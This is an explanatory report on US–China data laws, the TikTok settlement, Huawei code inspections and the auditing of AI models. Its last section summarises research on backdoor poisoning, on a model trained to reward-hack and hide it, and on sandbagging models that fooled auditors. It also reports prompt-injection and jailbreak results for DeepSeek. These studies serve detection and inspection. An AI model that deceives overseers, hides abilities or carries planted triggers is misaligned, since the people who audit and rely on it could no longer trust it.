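China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law adds that companies must cooperate when police or security agencies need data for an investigation or national security. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the law doesn't require a court's permission. Chinese officials say that neither law obliges companies to break foreign law. The texts allow that reading, but a company that relied on it to refuse a request would have no independent court to support it.

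Under the Data Security Law, a company that refuses a request from the Chinese authorities faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. A company that gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. The fines give some idea of the government's priorities, though they probably aren't what a company in China would fear most.

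American law also reaches data stored abroad. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft could retrieve them from the United States, but it argued that an American warrant didn't extend to Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. Investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of messages.

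Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time, but doesn't approve each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

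Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and companies must still obey them. The orders expire on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Without a renewal, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

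The reformers in Congress want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected material for Americans' communications. That would not help a user in Shanghai, who would gain a good deal if the whole section expired. American courts are more independent than Chinese ones, and companies do use them to contest orders, but that independence protects the Shanghai user much less than it protects someone in Chicago.

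The two countries' laws can conflict, leaving a company unable to obey both. If an American court orders an American firm to produce records it stores in Shanghai, Chinese law forbids the firm to comply without Beijing's approval, but the CLOUD Act applies wherever the records are stored. The court may consider this conflict and still insist on the records. Storing the data in China therefore lets Beijing punish the firm for complying, which may deter the firm, but it does not put the data beyond the court's reach.

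### Apple in Guizhou and Tesla's data centre

To comply with China's data storage rules, Apple handed the operation of iCloud, its online storage service, for mainland Chinese accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government in February 2018. It also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China. Until then, the keys had been in the United States, and Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get an account's contents.

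In a 2021 investigation based partly on internal documents, The New York Times reported that Chinese state employees physically manage the computers and that the keys are kept in the same data centres as the data they protect. Chinese authorities now send their requests to the Guizhou company instead of Apple, which helps Apple avoid an American law against giving customers' messages to foreign police. Apple replied that it controls the keys and had never compromised its users' security. The newspaper found no evidence that the government had used the arrangement to secretly access accounts. But it reported that Apple provided the contents of Chinese accounts in nine cases in the three years after the 2017 storage law, having provided none before it.

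Apple gained the right to keep offering iCloud in one of its largest markets, and the Chinese government gained a legal route to the data that doesn't go through the American government. Apple's assurance that it controls the keys is less comforting to Beijing than to Apple's customers, because if it is true, an American court could treat the data as still under Apple's control. If it is false, the Chinese state may be able to read the data without Apple's help. Apple's optional end-to-end encryption, which it announced in 2022 and said it would also offer in China, would put most of the data out of both governments' reach, but only for users who turn it on.

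Tesla has kept more control over its own operation. In May 2021, after Chinese authorities had restricted its cars at military sites and some state agencies because of the cars' cameras, Tesla announced a data centre in China for data from all the cars it sold there. Restrictions continued, and in 2022 the authorities barred Teslas for two months from Beidaihe, a resort where Communist Party leaders meet in summer. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association and a state cybersecurity centre announced that Tesla's cars had met requirements such as blurring faces outside the car and processing cabin data inside it. Tesla said that local authorities then began to lift their restrictions. The inspectors' findings about how the cars handled data seem to have mattered more than where the data was stored, although politics may also have helped, since the announcement coincided with a visit to Beijing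 by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

Localisation also kept Tesla from training on its Chinese video in America. Musk told investors in January 2025 that China wouldn't let the company take the video out of the country and that the American government wouldn't let it train in China. Tesla had instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. For a company that sells AI, this may be the greatest drawback of localisation, because data improve a model only if the company can combine them with enough compute.

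### China's proposals for common rules

China has twice proposed international rules that would address these conflicts. In September 2020 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a Global Data Security Initiative. Governments would promise not to make their companies bring data from abroad home for storage, and not to obtain data from companies when it is located in another country, unless that country agrees. Police who needed such data would use legal assistance agreements. Technology companies would promise not to install back doors. Wang added that China had not asked companies to hand over foreign data in breach of other countries' laws, and would not do so.

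If both countries kept these promises, the police in Shanghai could not use the engineer's account, and American prosecutors could not have bypassed Ireland. But nobody could verify that the promises were being kept, because intelligence agencies issue their orders in secret and companies in both countries often can't disclose them. The United States didn't take up the initiative, which came a month after the Trump administration expanded its "Clean Network" campaign to remove Chinese carriers, apps and cloud services from American networks. In 2022 the United States and several partners set up a separate forum, without China, for certifying companies' privacy practices across borders.

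China's second proposal, the Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative of November 2024, concentrates on trade. It supports the movement of data for ordinary business and opposes both discriminatory restrictions against particular countries and the overly broad use of national security to justify restrictions. About five weeks later, the US Justice Department announced its final rule, which names China as a country of concern. In the press release, quoted by MeriTalk, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said that adversaries' exploitation of Americans' data posed an "extraordinary national security threat". The rule had been in preparation since February, so it wasn't a reply to the initiative, but it showed how far apart the two governments were. China's own position is somewhat less open than the initiative suggests. Its category of important data can cover almost anything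 that officials connect with national security, and its Data Security Law allows it to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it.

### Localisation and the four channels of risk

Localisation restricts the flow of data to a product's maker, which is only one of the four channels through which an AI-embedded product can do harm. It makes routine copying abroad illegal, gives local inspectors a site to visit, and usually forces a foreign government to go through the company to get the records. It nearly stops the flow only when nobody abroad can log in, the maker doesn't hold the encryption keys, and the company running the server doesn't answer to the other government. Even then, a model trained on the local data can carry traces of it across the border in its weights, because large models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

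Storing data at home doesn't prevent foreign influence. An app could keep every American user's viewing history in Ohio and run its recommendation algorithm there too, using settings that somebody in Beijing chose. Local storage doesn't prevent hidden behaviour either, since a driving system trained to misread a certain road sign will misread it wherever the car's records are kept.

Localisation also doesn't stop a manufacturer from controlling its products remotely, and that control can undo the protection localisation does provide. If Yutong stored all the data from Oslo's buses in Norway, it could still update the buses' software so that the next day's data went somewhere else.

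## What did the TikTok settlement change about control of its algorithm?

Since January 2026 an American company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, has been responsible for running TikTok's recommendation algorithm in the United States and retraining it on American users' data. ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, holds only a minority stake in the joint venture but still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. How much influence ByteDance keeps depends largely on the terms of the licence, which the companies have not published.

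The TikTok case is the fullest test so far of a negotiated arrangement over a rival country's data and algorithm. The first design, Project Texas, would have let ByteDance keep TikTok under American oversight. American officials rejected it, and in the second design ByteDance gave up most of the ownership.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington described how TikTok's algorithm works. The software gathers a pool of candidate videos for each user, and machine-learning models score and rank them by their likely appeal. For example, a model might predict that a user has a 60% chance of finishing a cooking video and a 5% chance of sharing it. The software combines such predictions into a score, and engineers choose how much a share counts compared with a finished view. Employees can also promote a video by hand, which TikTok calls "heating", or hold one back.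 Whoever runs the app could slant what users see by changing the training data, the scoring or the list of heated videos, and a viewer would be unlikely to notice.

### Project Texas and why officials rejected it

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and in 2021 the two sides paused the case to look for a solution short of a sale. ByteDance made its final offer in August 2022. It carried out parts of the plan without waiting for an agreement. TikTok (2024) later said in a petition to the appeals court that this had cost more than $2 billion.

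The plan created a separate American unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to run the service and guard the data. The US government would have approved its senior managers and its three directors, none of whom could have ties to ByteDance. But ByteDance would still have owned the unit through other subsidiaries, and officials predicted that the unit's staff would not resist Chinese demands passed down from the parent. In December 2022, seven months after the unit was formed, ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to track journalists. The agreement was not in force, so this is better evidence of ByteDance's conduct than of how the plan would have worked.

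Oracle would have stored most personal data about American users, and ByteDance could have seen it only under procedures the US government had approved. Public posts, data that users had agreed to share and certain technical fields could still have gone to ByteDance. Officials objected that a monitor might see this data leave the country but be unable to tell a routine engineering transfer from one that served Chinese intelligence.

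Oracle would also have reviewed the source code, including the algorithm, and checked each update before installing it. According to PhoneArena's *It could take up to three years to review TikTok's source code*, a government lawyer told the appeals court that the code had two billion lines, 40 times as many as Windows, and changed 1,000 times a day. One of the judges cited an estimate that a review would take three years, not counting updates. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so whoever made the estimate must have assumed that software would do most of the reading.

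TikTok's expert witness replied that the two billion lines covered the whole platform, including its servers, and that the iPhone app had only 18.6 million. Reviewers would scan the code automatically, read selected parts by hand, and then check only the changes. The plan gave Oracle 180 days for the first review. The two sides were partly applying different standards. TikTok described normal industry practice, which is good at finding known kinds of flaws, while the government wanted assurance against a state that might deliberately hide something in the code.

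Besides citing the size of the code, officials made the stronger argument that China could exert influence through TikTok's ordinary commercial features even if Oracle verified every line. The heating tool, for example, uses the same code to promote a concert or propaganda. TikTok's expert answered that each heated campaign would have an identification number and need the American unit's approval, and that auditors could check the records. These controls would probably have caught an employee in Beijing who promoted videos without permission, but they would have helped less if the American staff had approved a slanted campaign for an apparently commercial reason.

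Finally, the government would have gained the power to stop the service, which TikTok called a "kill switch". It could have used this power for listed breaches, such as installing code that Oracle hadn't reviewed, but not merely because intelligence agencies believed that China was manipulating the algorithm. It would also have had to detect a breach in time, and ByteDance could have contested the decision in court. TikTok's witness said that no comparable agreement had included a remedy this strong.

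Officials told ByteDance in March 2023 that its plan, Project Texas, was not enough. TikTok's lawyers complained, in a letter that Axios (2024) describes, that officials had started to withdraw from the talks in August 2022 and had never explained why. The government told the court that it had kept asking ByteDance questions during those months. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's central point, that the plan would ultimately have relied on trusting ByteDance to comply. Project Texas therefore still depended partly on good faith, which a trust architecture is supposed to make unnecessary.

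The US government conceded that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. But it said ByteDance had censored content outside China at China's demand, and the judges found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied this. They treated most of the dispute over Project Texas as a matter of judgement, and they deferred to the government's judgement on national security. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that the technical safeguards would have failed.

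### The divestiture law and the Supreme Court

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance carried out a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that a sale meets two conditions. First, no foreign adversary may still control the app, which means, among other things, that ByteDance must own less than 20%. Second, the app may have no continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including any cooperation on operating a recommendation algorithm or any agreement on sharing data.

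The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, with no justice dissenting. The Court relied on the danger to Americans' data. It did not decide whether the fear of covert manipulation, which the appeals court had also accepted, would have justified the law by itself. Justice Gorsuch approved of leaving that question open, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

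The algorithm mattered to the Court's reasoning in one respect. The government said ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China and had refused to stop. A law meant to protect data could therefore also forbid cooperation on the algorithm.

Trump returned to office three days after the ruling and chose not to enforce the law. Between January and September 2025, he issued five orders delaying enforcement, although the law allows only one extension of at most 90 days. In the last order, on September 25, he approved the outline of a sale to a new joint venture and declared that the sale would count as a qualified divestiture once complete. On January 22, 2026, the joint venture announced that it was in place.

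### Who owns and runs TikTok now

ByteDance holds 19.9% of the joint venture, just under the legal limit. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15% each. DW reported before completion that new investors would hold 50% and a second group 30.1%. The second group consists of affiliates of existing ByteDance investors, so some of the venture's other owners also gain when ByteDance does well.

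The joint venture controls American users' data and decides what content to remove. Oracle stores the data and the algorithm in its American cloud and helps review the source code. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still owns, still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States and connects the American service to TikTok elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the deal will keep earning ByteDance meaningful revenue and looks much like what the company had proposed years before.

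| | Project Texas, as offered in 2022 | Joint venture, from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance, through subsidiaries | ByteDance 19.9%, other investors 80.1% |
| Directors of the American company | Three, with no ByteDance ties and with US government approval | Seven, including the chief executive of TikTok's global business |
| American users' data | In Oracle's cloud, with exceptions | In Oracle's cloud |
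| Algorithm | ByteDance develops it, Oracle inspects it | ByteDance owns it, the joint venture retrains, tests and updates it |
| Review of source code | Oracle, with a separate inspector | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Government power to stop the service | For listed breaches | None announced |

The settlement most resembles Project Texas in its technical safeguards. The biggest change is in who appoints the managers. ByteDance can no longer dismiss a manager who refuses its instructions, which answers one of the government's objections to the earlier plan.

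Outside inspection may have become weaker. The joint venture says that third-party cybersecurity experts will audit and certify its privacy and security programme, but its announcement does not name them. The programme follows recognised American and international standards that cover areas such as access controls and encryption, so a company could meet all of them even if its algorithm favoured one side in an election. Oracle was going to be a contractor under Project Texas. It is now also an owner, so it profits when the app attracts more viewers.

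### What retraining can and cannot change

Retraining changes the model weights that turn a user's history into predictions. Engineers can train from scratch, which discards whatever ByteDance's earlier training had put in the weights, or adjust ByteDance's existing weights, in which case some of the old behaviour may survive. The joint venture's promise to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm could mean either method.

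Even with new weights, the source code still determines which videos the system considers recommending, what the models try to predict and how much it counts when a user shares a video. The joint venture could change the code too, if its licence allows it and its engineers understand the system well enough. In 2024 TikTok told the appeals court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code.

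One clear benefit of retraining in Oracle's cloud is that the American version of the algorithm no longer needs to be trained in China on American data. The Supreme Court's ruling linked the algorithm to data protection because of that practice.

The most important undisclosed fact about the settlement is probably whether a licence would cover a single copy of the algorithm or also regular improvements from ByteDance. If ByteDance only handed over a copy once, it would have little influence over later versions. Supplying regular improvements would keep the American app up to date, but would look very much like the cooperation that the 2024 law forbids.

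### TikTok returns to government devices

A separate law from 2022 bans TikTok from federal government devices. It covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or an entity that ByteDance owns. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban no longer applied to the American app. Its opinion, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), interprets "owned" to mean a controlling stake, which ByteDance no longer has. The office also reasoned that ByteDance had not "developed" the current version, because the joint venture was retraining the algorithm.

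On August 10 the White House budget director withdrew the government's instructions for enforcing the ban. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) tells agencies that TikTok "may be used on government devices". Agencies can still forbid it for their own reasons.

The legal argument is stronger on ownership than on development. A minority shareholder can't normally overrule a board that wants to protect data. But retraining a model on new data doesn't mean a company wrote the software around it, and the opinion never discusses ByteDance's licence. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* argues that the app is plainly a successor to the banned one, because users never had to download a new one. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at a privacy research group, sees "very little benefit for very high risk", according to EPIC's *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it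 comes next* (2026).

The opinion adds little evidence about security. Its facts about how the joint venture works come mainly from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. The office also describes the company as "wholly controlled by American interests", although MGX, one of the three managing investors, belongs to Abu Dhabi.

### Critics in both countries

Some American critics think the separation exists mostly on paper. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) ask the appeals court to find that the sale broke the 2024 law. Tan and Reid own shares in the parent companies of YouTube and Instagram, and Doe is a former ByteDance employee who lost his job and is suing under a pseudonym. All three say the deal cost them money, so they are not neutral.

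They allege that the joint venture relies on ByteDance's engineers, lawyers and office software. They also point out that app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app, and that the app has the same identification number in several other countries. Anyone can check the listing, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because one app can connect to different servers and algorithms in different countries.

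The most serious allegation from Tan and his co-petitioners is that ByteDance still receives information drawn from American user data. They say the joint venture's data scientists are mostly new and need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of the data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance, usually as totals and averages instead of individual records. According to the general counsel's letter, ByteDance's staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the secure system. That does not rule out the alleged practice, in which the joint venture's own staff retrieve the data and pass on the results. The court had not ruled on any of this by late July, when it referred the government's motion to dismiss to another panel of judges (Vamshidhar and Ligon, 2026, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*).

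TikTok's American business might have been sold without ByteDance's algorithm. The businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion for it and said he did not need the algorithm. The winning group paid $14 billion, according to the petitioners. McCourt's plan would have ended the argument over the licence, but he would have had to build a new recommendation system, which users might not have liked as much.

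Chinese critics say the United States wanted the company and used security as a pretext. In March 2024 a foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, accused Washington of following a robber's logic, which he described as seeing something good that belongs to someone else and finding a way to take it. The final terms give this complaint some support, since American investors gained a valuable business at a low price while ByteDance kept the technology at the centre of the dispute. But the security concern also had a basis, because China's intelligence law applies to ByteDance and the company's employees misused data to look for journalists' sources.

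### How export controls gave Beijing a veto

China could influence the sale of TikTok through export controls, without owning any part of it. In late August 2020, about three weeks after Trump's first orders against the app, Chinese ministries added several technologies to their list of restricted exports. One was personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which closely describes TikTok's algorithm. A company must get official consent before it begins substantive negotiations to export a restricted technology, and then a licence before it transfers anything. The rules also cover licensing and technical services, so ByteDance could not avoid them by licensing the algorithm instead of selling it.

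In March 2023, on the day TikTok's chief executive testified in Congress, China's commerce ministry said a sale of TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need the government's approval. China's revised list of export restrictions that December still covered recommendation technology.

Beijing used this power in April 2025. The White House had a deal nearly ready when Trump announced steep new tariffs, and ByteDance then told American officials that China would not approve the deal until the two governments had discussed trade. After talks in Madrid that September, a senior Chinese internet regulator said the two governments had agreed on an arrangement that included licensing the algorithm. When the joint venture was announced, Trump publicly thanked President Xi for "approving the Deal".

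American law prohibited TikTok as long as ByteDance cooperated on its algorithm, and Chinese law prohibited ByteDance from transferring the algorithm without permission. Licensing the algorithm satisfied both governments because Xi's officials permitted it and Trump determined that it left no operational relationship between ByteDance and the American app. A future president or an American court could decide that the same contract does leave such a relationship.

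China may soon extend this kind of control. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

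If the final rules keep that distinction, a Chinese company could serve a restricted model to American customers from a data centre in China without an export licence, but would need one to install the model in the United States. That would discourage the arrangement that made the TikTok settlement possible. The American government would need Beijing's permission before it could inspect a Chinese model or have an American company run it.

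### What other products could borrow

Other foreign makers could divide the work in the same way, by licensing their software to a local company that runs it on local servers, retrains it on local data and checks updates before releasing them. For example, a Norwegian company could hold the key that signs updates for Yutong's buses in Oslo. This would probably work better for buses than for TikTok, because engineers can more easily test whether an update affects the brakes than whether a video feed has a political slant.

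Few products earn enough to cover the cost of this arrangement. TikTok has about 200 million American users, and the figures in Tan's petition imply annual American sales of around $10 billion. ByteDance could spend $2 billion on safeguards and still have a business worth keeping. A company that sells baby monitors or small drones would more likely leave the market. Several makers might share one local operator to reduce the cost, but each would have to accept that the operator also handles its rivals' software.

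The legal pressure was also unusual. Congress named ByteDance in the law, and the procedure for adding other companies covers only apps and websites that let users share content and have more than a million monthly users. It would not cover a car or a hip implant. The Supreme Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

Above all, the arrangement was not reciprocal. Beijing gained a say over the terms, but no American company gained the right to offer a similar service in China, which still blocks Facebook and YouTube. Neither government accepted the other's inspectors or agreed to a test that both would apply. A reciprocal version might let a Chinese company run an American app in China under licence and retrain the app's algorithm there, but that company would also have to apply Chinese censorship rules. Apple's arrangement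 in Guizhou is the nearest existing counterpart, but Washington received nothing in return for it.

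## What can inspectors learn from a product's code or a model's weights?

Inspectors can find careless mistakes in a product's code and, with a lot of work, confirm that the product runs the code they read. They can't yet show that a trained AI model has no hidden behaviour, even if its maker gives them everything. The best evidence on code comes from Britain, which spent a decade examining equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The evidence on models comes mostly from experiments in which some researchers plant a hidden behaviour and others try to find it.

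The dispute over TikTok was largely about source code, but a government that asks for "access to the algorithm" could be asking for any of six things.

| What the maker provides | What inspectors can learn | What they could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the maker claims about the design and data | Design ideas |
| Answers to test queries | How the system behaves in the cases they try | Some of its abilities, by training another model on the answers |
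| Source code | How the software collects data, installs updates and uses the model | The program |
| Model weights | Behaviour in unlimited private tests, and a little about the internal workings | The trained model |
| Training data | Whether anyone included doctored or slanted examples | The material for training a rival |
| The running system and its updates | What the product does today, with real users | Users' data |

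The source code of a Chinese car in Chicago would show whether its software can upload video from the cameras, but it would not explain why the steering network turned left. With the weights, inspectors could run that network through a million simulated road scenes without the maker knowing which scenes they had chosen.

Even test queries can expose a model to copying if there are enough of them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. An inspector who asks a few thousand questions learns much less. Sharing source code and weights is riskier, so makers usually prefer to show them in a locked room on computers that inspectors can't connect to anything else.

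### The Huawei centre in Britain

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the staff's primary obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the managing director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the board reported on the centre every year. It hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters in China wasn't interfering with the centre, and they found no major concerns.

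The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three reports concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board downgraded this to "limited assurance". Its *Annual Report 2018* reports that Huawei had been sending the centre only part of its source code, and that when Huawei delivered the code again, every new package contained more. The centre also couldn't show that the code it reviewed was the code in Britain's networks.

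Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Telephone companies install only the binary, so inspectors who have read the source code have to compile it themselves and compare the result with the installed binary. The two files can differ even if the maker is honest, because some compilers produce a slightly different file each time, for example by recording the date in it.

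Huawei's working methods made the comparison much harder. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) found leftovers from earlier projects on the computers that compiled the code. Some of the tools were long out of date and gave different results from the same input. Components with apparently identical version numbers had different contents. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the centre got one of four trial products to compile consistently, but British companies couldn't install that version because it depended on other software that their networks didn't have.

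The same report found "no material progress" on the problems from the year before. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also redefined some safe memory functions to call unsafe ones, so an inspector reading the code would see the safe name even where an unsafe function was called.

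Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, did not believe that these defects came from Chinese state interference. Its judgement is significant because it had every reason to look for interference, but it covers only the defects that the inspectors found. A state that wanted a way into the network could also use a flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake, and inspectors could not tell from the code alone whether it was deliberate.

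By the end of 2019 the centre had matched code to binary for eight product builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) doubted that this would last, because each match had required a special project instead of resulting from Huawei's normal process. The centre had also found a flaw so serious that it withheld the details from Huawei until British companies could protect themselves. The board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability reported to it during 2020 but had made "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected.

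American sanctions did more than any of these findings to end Huawei's role in Britain's 5G networks. In May 2020 the US government restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have had to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or build its own tools, and the NCSC concluded that it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results. The sanctions could also have stopped Huawei from sending products and designs to its own evaluation centre, so Huawei moved the centre into a separate company. In July 2020 the British government ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

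The annual reports on the inspections stopped appearing after 2021, according to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans reported in June 2024 that the government had closed the oversight board.

The centre was good at finding flaws, reporting several hundred in 2018 alone, and British officials came to know the equipment well enough to direct repairs themselves if they had to. But this took about 40 specialists with rare skills, working on one company's products for a decade. The board also pointed out that a match between code and binary does not show that the code is safe.

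### Windows in Beijing

As a customer of Microsoft, China faced the same problem. In February 2003, according to Microsoft (2003), a Chinese certification centre signed an agreement for controlled access to the Windows source code. A review laboratory opened in Beijing that September. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) names seven partners that could use the laboratory, including research institutes from two ministries.

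Microsoft opened a "transparency center" in Beijing in 2016. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*, visits to its remaining centres last from one day to two weeks. Visitors can search the code, bring tools that Microsoft has approved, and compare individual binaries with the ones Microsoft ships. The US government, comparing Windows with TikTok in court, said Windows has about 50 million lines of code. If that figure is right, a team with ten working days would have to read 5 million lines a day to cover all of it. A visit is better suited to a narrow question, such as how Windows generates the random numbers that encryption depends on.

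The Chinese government wanted more than the chance to read Microsoft's source code. Fortune (2017) reported that, after a two-year security review, Microsoft announced an edition of Windows 10 for Chinese officials that let them use their own encryption. The Wall Street Journal's *New Windows Unveiled for China* adds that Microsoft's Chinese partner could inspect the source code but not change it. With its own encryption, China no longer had to decide whether to trust Microsoft's, but it still had to rely on Microsoft for the rest of the system.

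Source-code review also worried some Americans, who feared that China could copy the technology or learn to spy better (Fortune, 2016). The fear about spying is hard to dispel, because anyone who searches code for a planted back door will also find accidental flaws that a spy could use. In August 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had confirmed closing its transparency centres in China. Microsoft was also limiting the early warnings about flaws that it gave Chinese security companies, after suspicions that some had leaked them. China had told government offices in late 2023 to favour domestic operating systems. Twenty years of access had not persuaded either government to rely on the other's companies, though relations had also become much worse for other reasons.

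### Hidden behaviour in trained models

A neural network makes part of Huawei's problem easier. Inspectors can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and check it against the file in the car, without compiling anything. But they can't read the weights as they would read source code. They could repeat the training to check that the weights came from the declared data, but this could cost as much as the original run and might still produce slightly different numbers.

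Planting a hidden behaviour may take little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues mixed doctored documents into the training text of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The documents only taught the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something subtle. It does suggest that an inspector with access to all the training data might be looking for a few hundred documents among many millions.

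Access to the weights and training data made a large difference in an experiment on detecting hidden aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and to avoid admitting this. Four teams that didn't know the model's aim had three days to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send queries failed. Four teams is a small sample, and a maker that had planted a hidden aim could remove the incriminating documents before handing over its data.

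Inspectors did worse against models that hid their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team could not reliably tell which ones. Querying the models failed because the underperforming ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Further training worked better, since a single correct example was enough to bring out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the other models, which caused false alarms.

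Microsoft researchers reported a more hopeful result in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner uses a model's weights to look for signs that the model has memorised a trigger. It detected about 88% of the models in which a planted trigger produced one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. The scanner is also less suited to triggers that cause varied behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code. A state could also run the published method on its own model and adjust the model until the scanner found nothing.

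Access to weights therefore seems well worth having, because it makes tampering harder and more likely to be caught. But inspectors can't yet use it to certify that a model hasn't been tampered with.

### American tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, publishes the weights of its models, so the US government could test them without asking the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The center published the results in September 2025.

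Some of the tests placed malicious instructions in material that a model read while working on a user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them. When testers worded requests to get around a model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers that matched Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

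These are large differences, but they mostly show that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. A model that follows instructions planted by anyone exposes its user to criminals at least as much as to the Chinese government. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also faults the models on performance, cost and adoption, which have little to do with security. An inspector that also promotes its own country's products will have trouble convincing the other country of its findings. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests, so this evaluation is easier to check than most.

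DeepSeek had published its own safety results in *Nature* two weeks earlier. It rated its R1 model as moderately safe, about as safe as an older OpenAI model, and said that a separate filtering system made its own service safer. People who download the weights don't get that filter, so both sets of results could be right. China's foreign ministry has mostly addressed issues other than model safety. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025, the ministry said that China never required companies to collect data illegally, and it objected to turning technology into a political issue. Chinese researchers also test models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the US and Chinese models it tested had crossed its red lines.

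The American office later ran similar tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and NIST published a "CCP alignment score" for it alongside scores for other models. The office found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English, so an inspector who tested only in English would have missed most of it.

The closest public example of a trigger in a widely used model came from the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025. It gave DeepSeek's R1 programming tasks, and 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike didn't think DeepSeek had done this deliberately, and suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. To find the pattern, CrowdStrike had to guess which words might matter and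 send tens of thousands of requests.

### China's registry of algorithms

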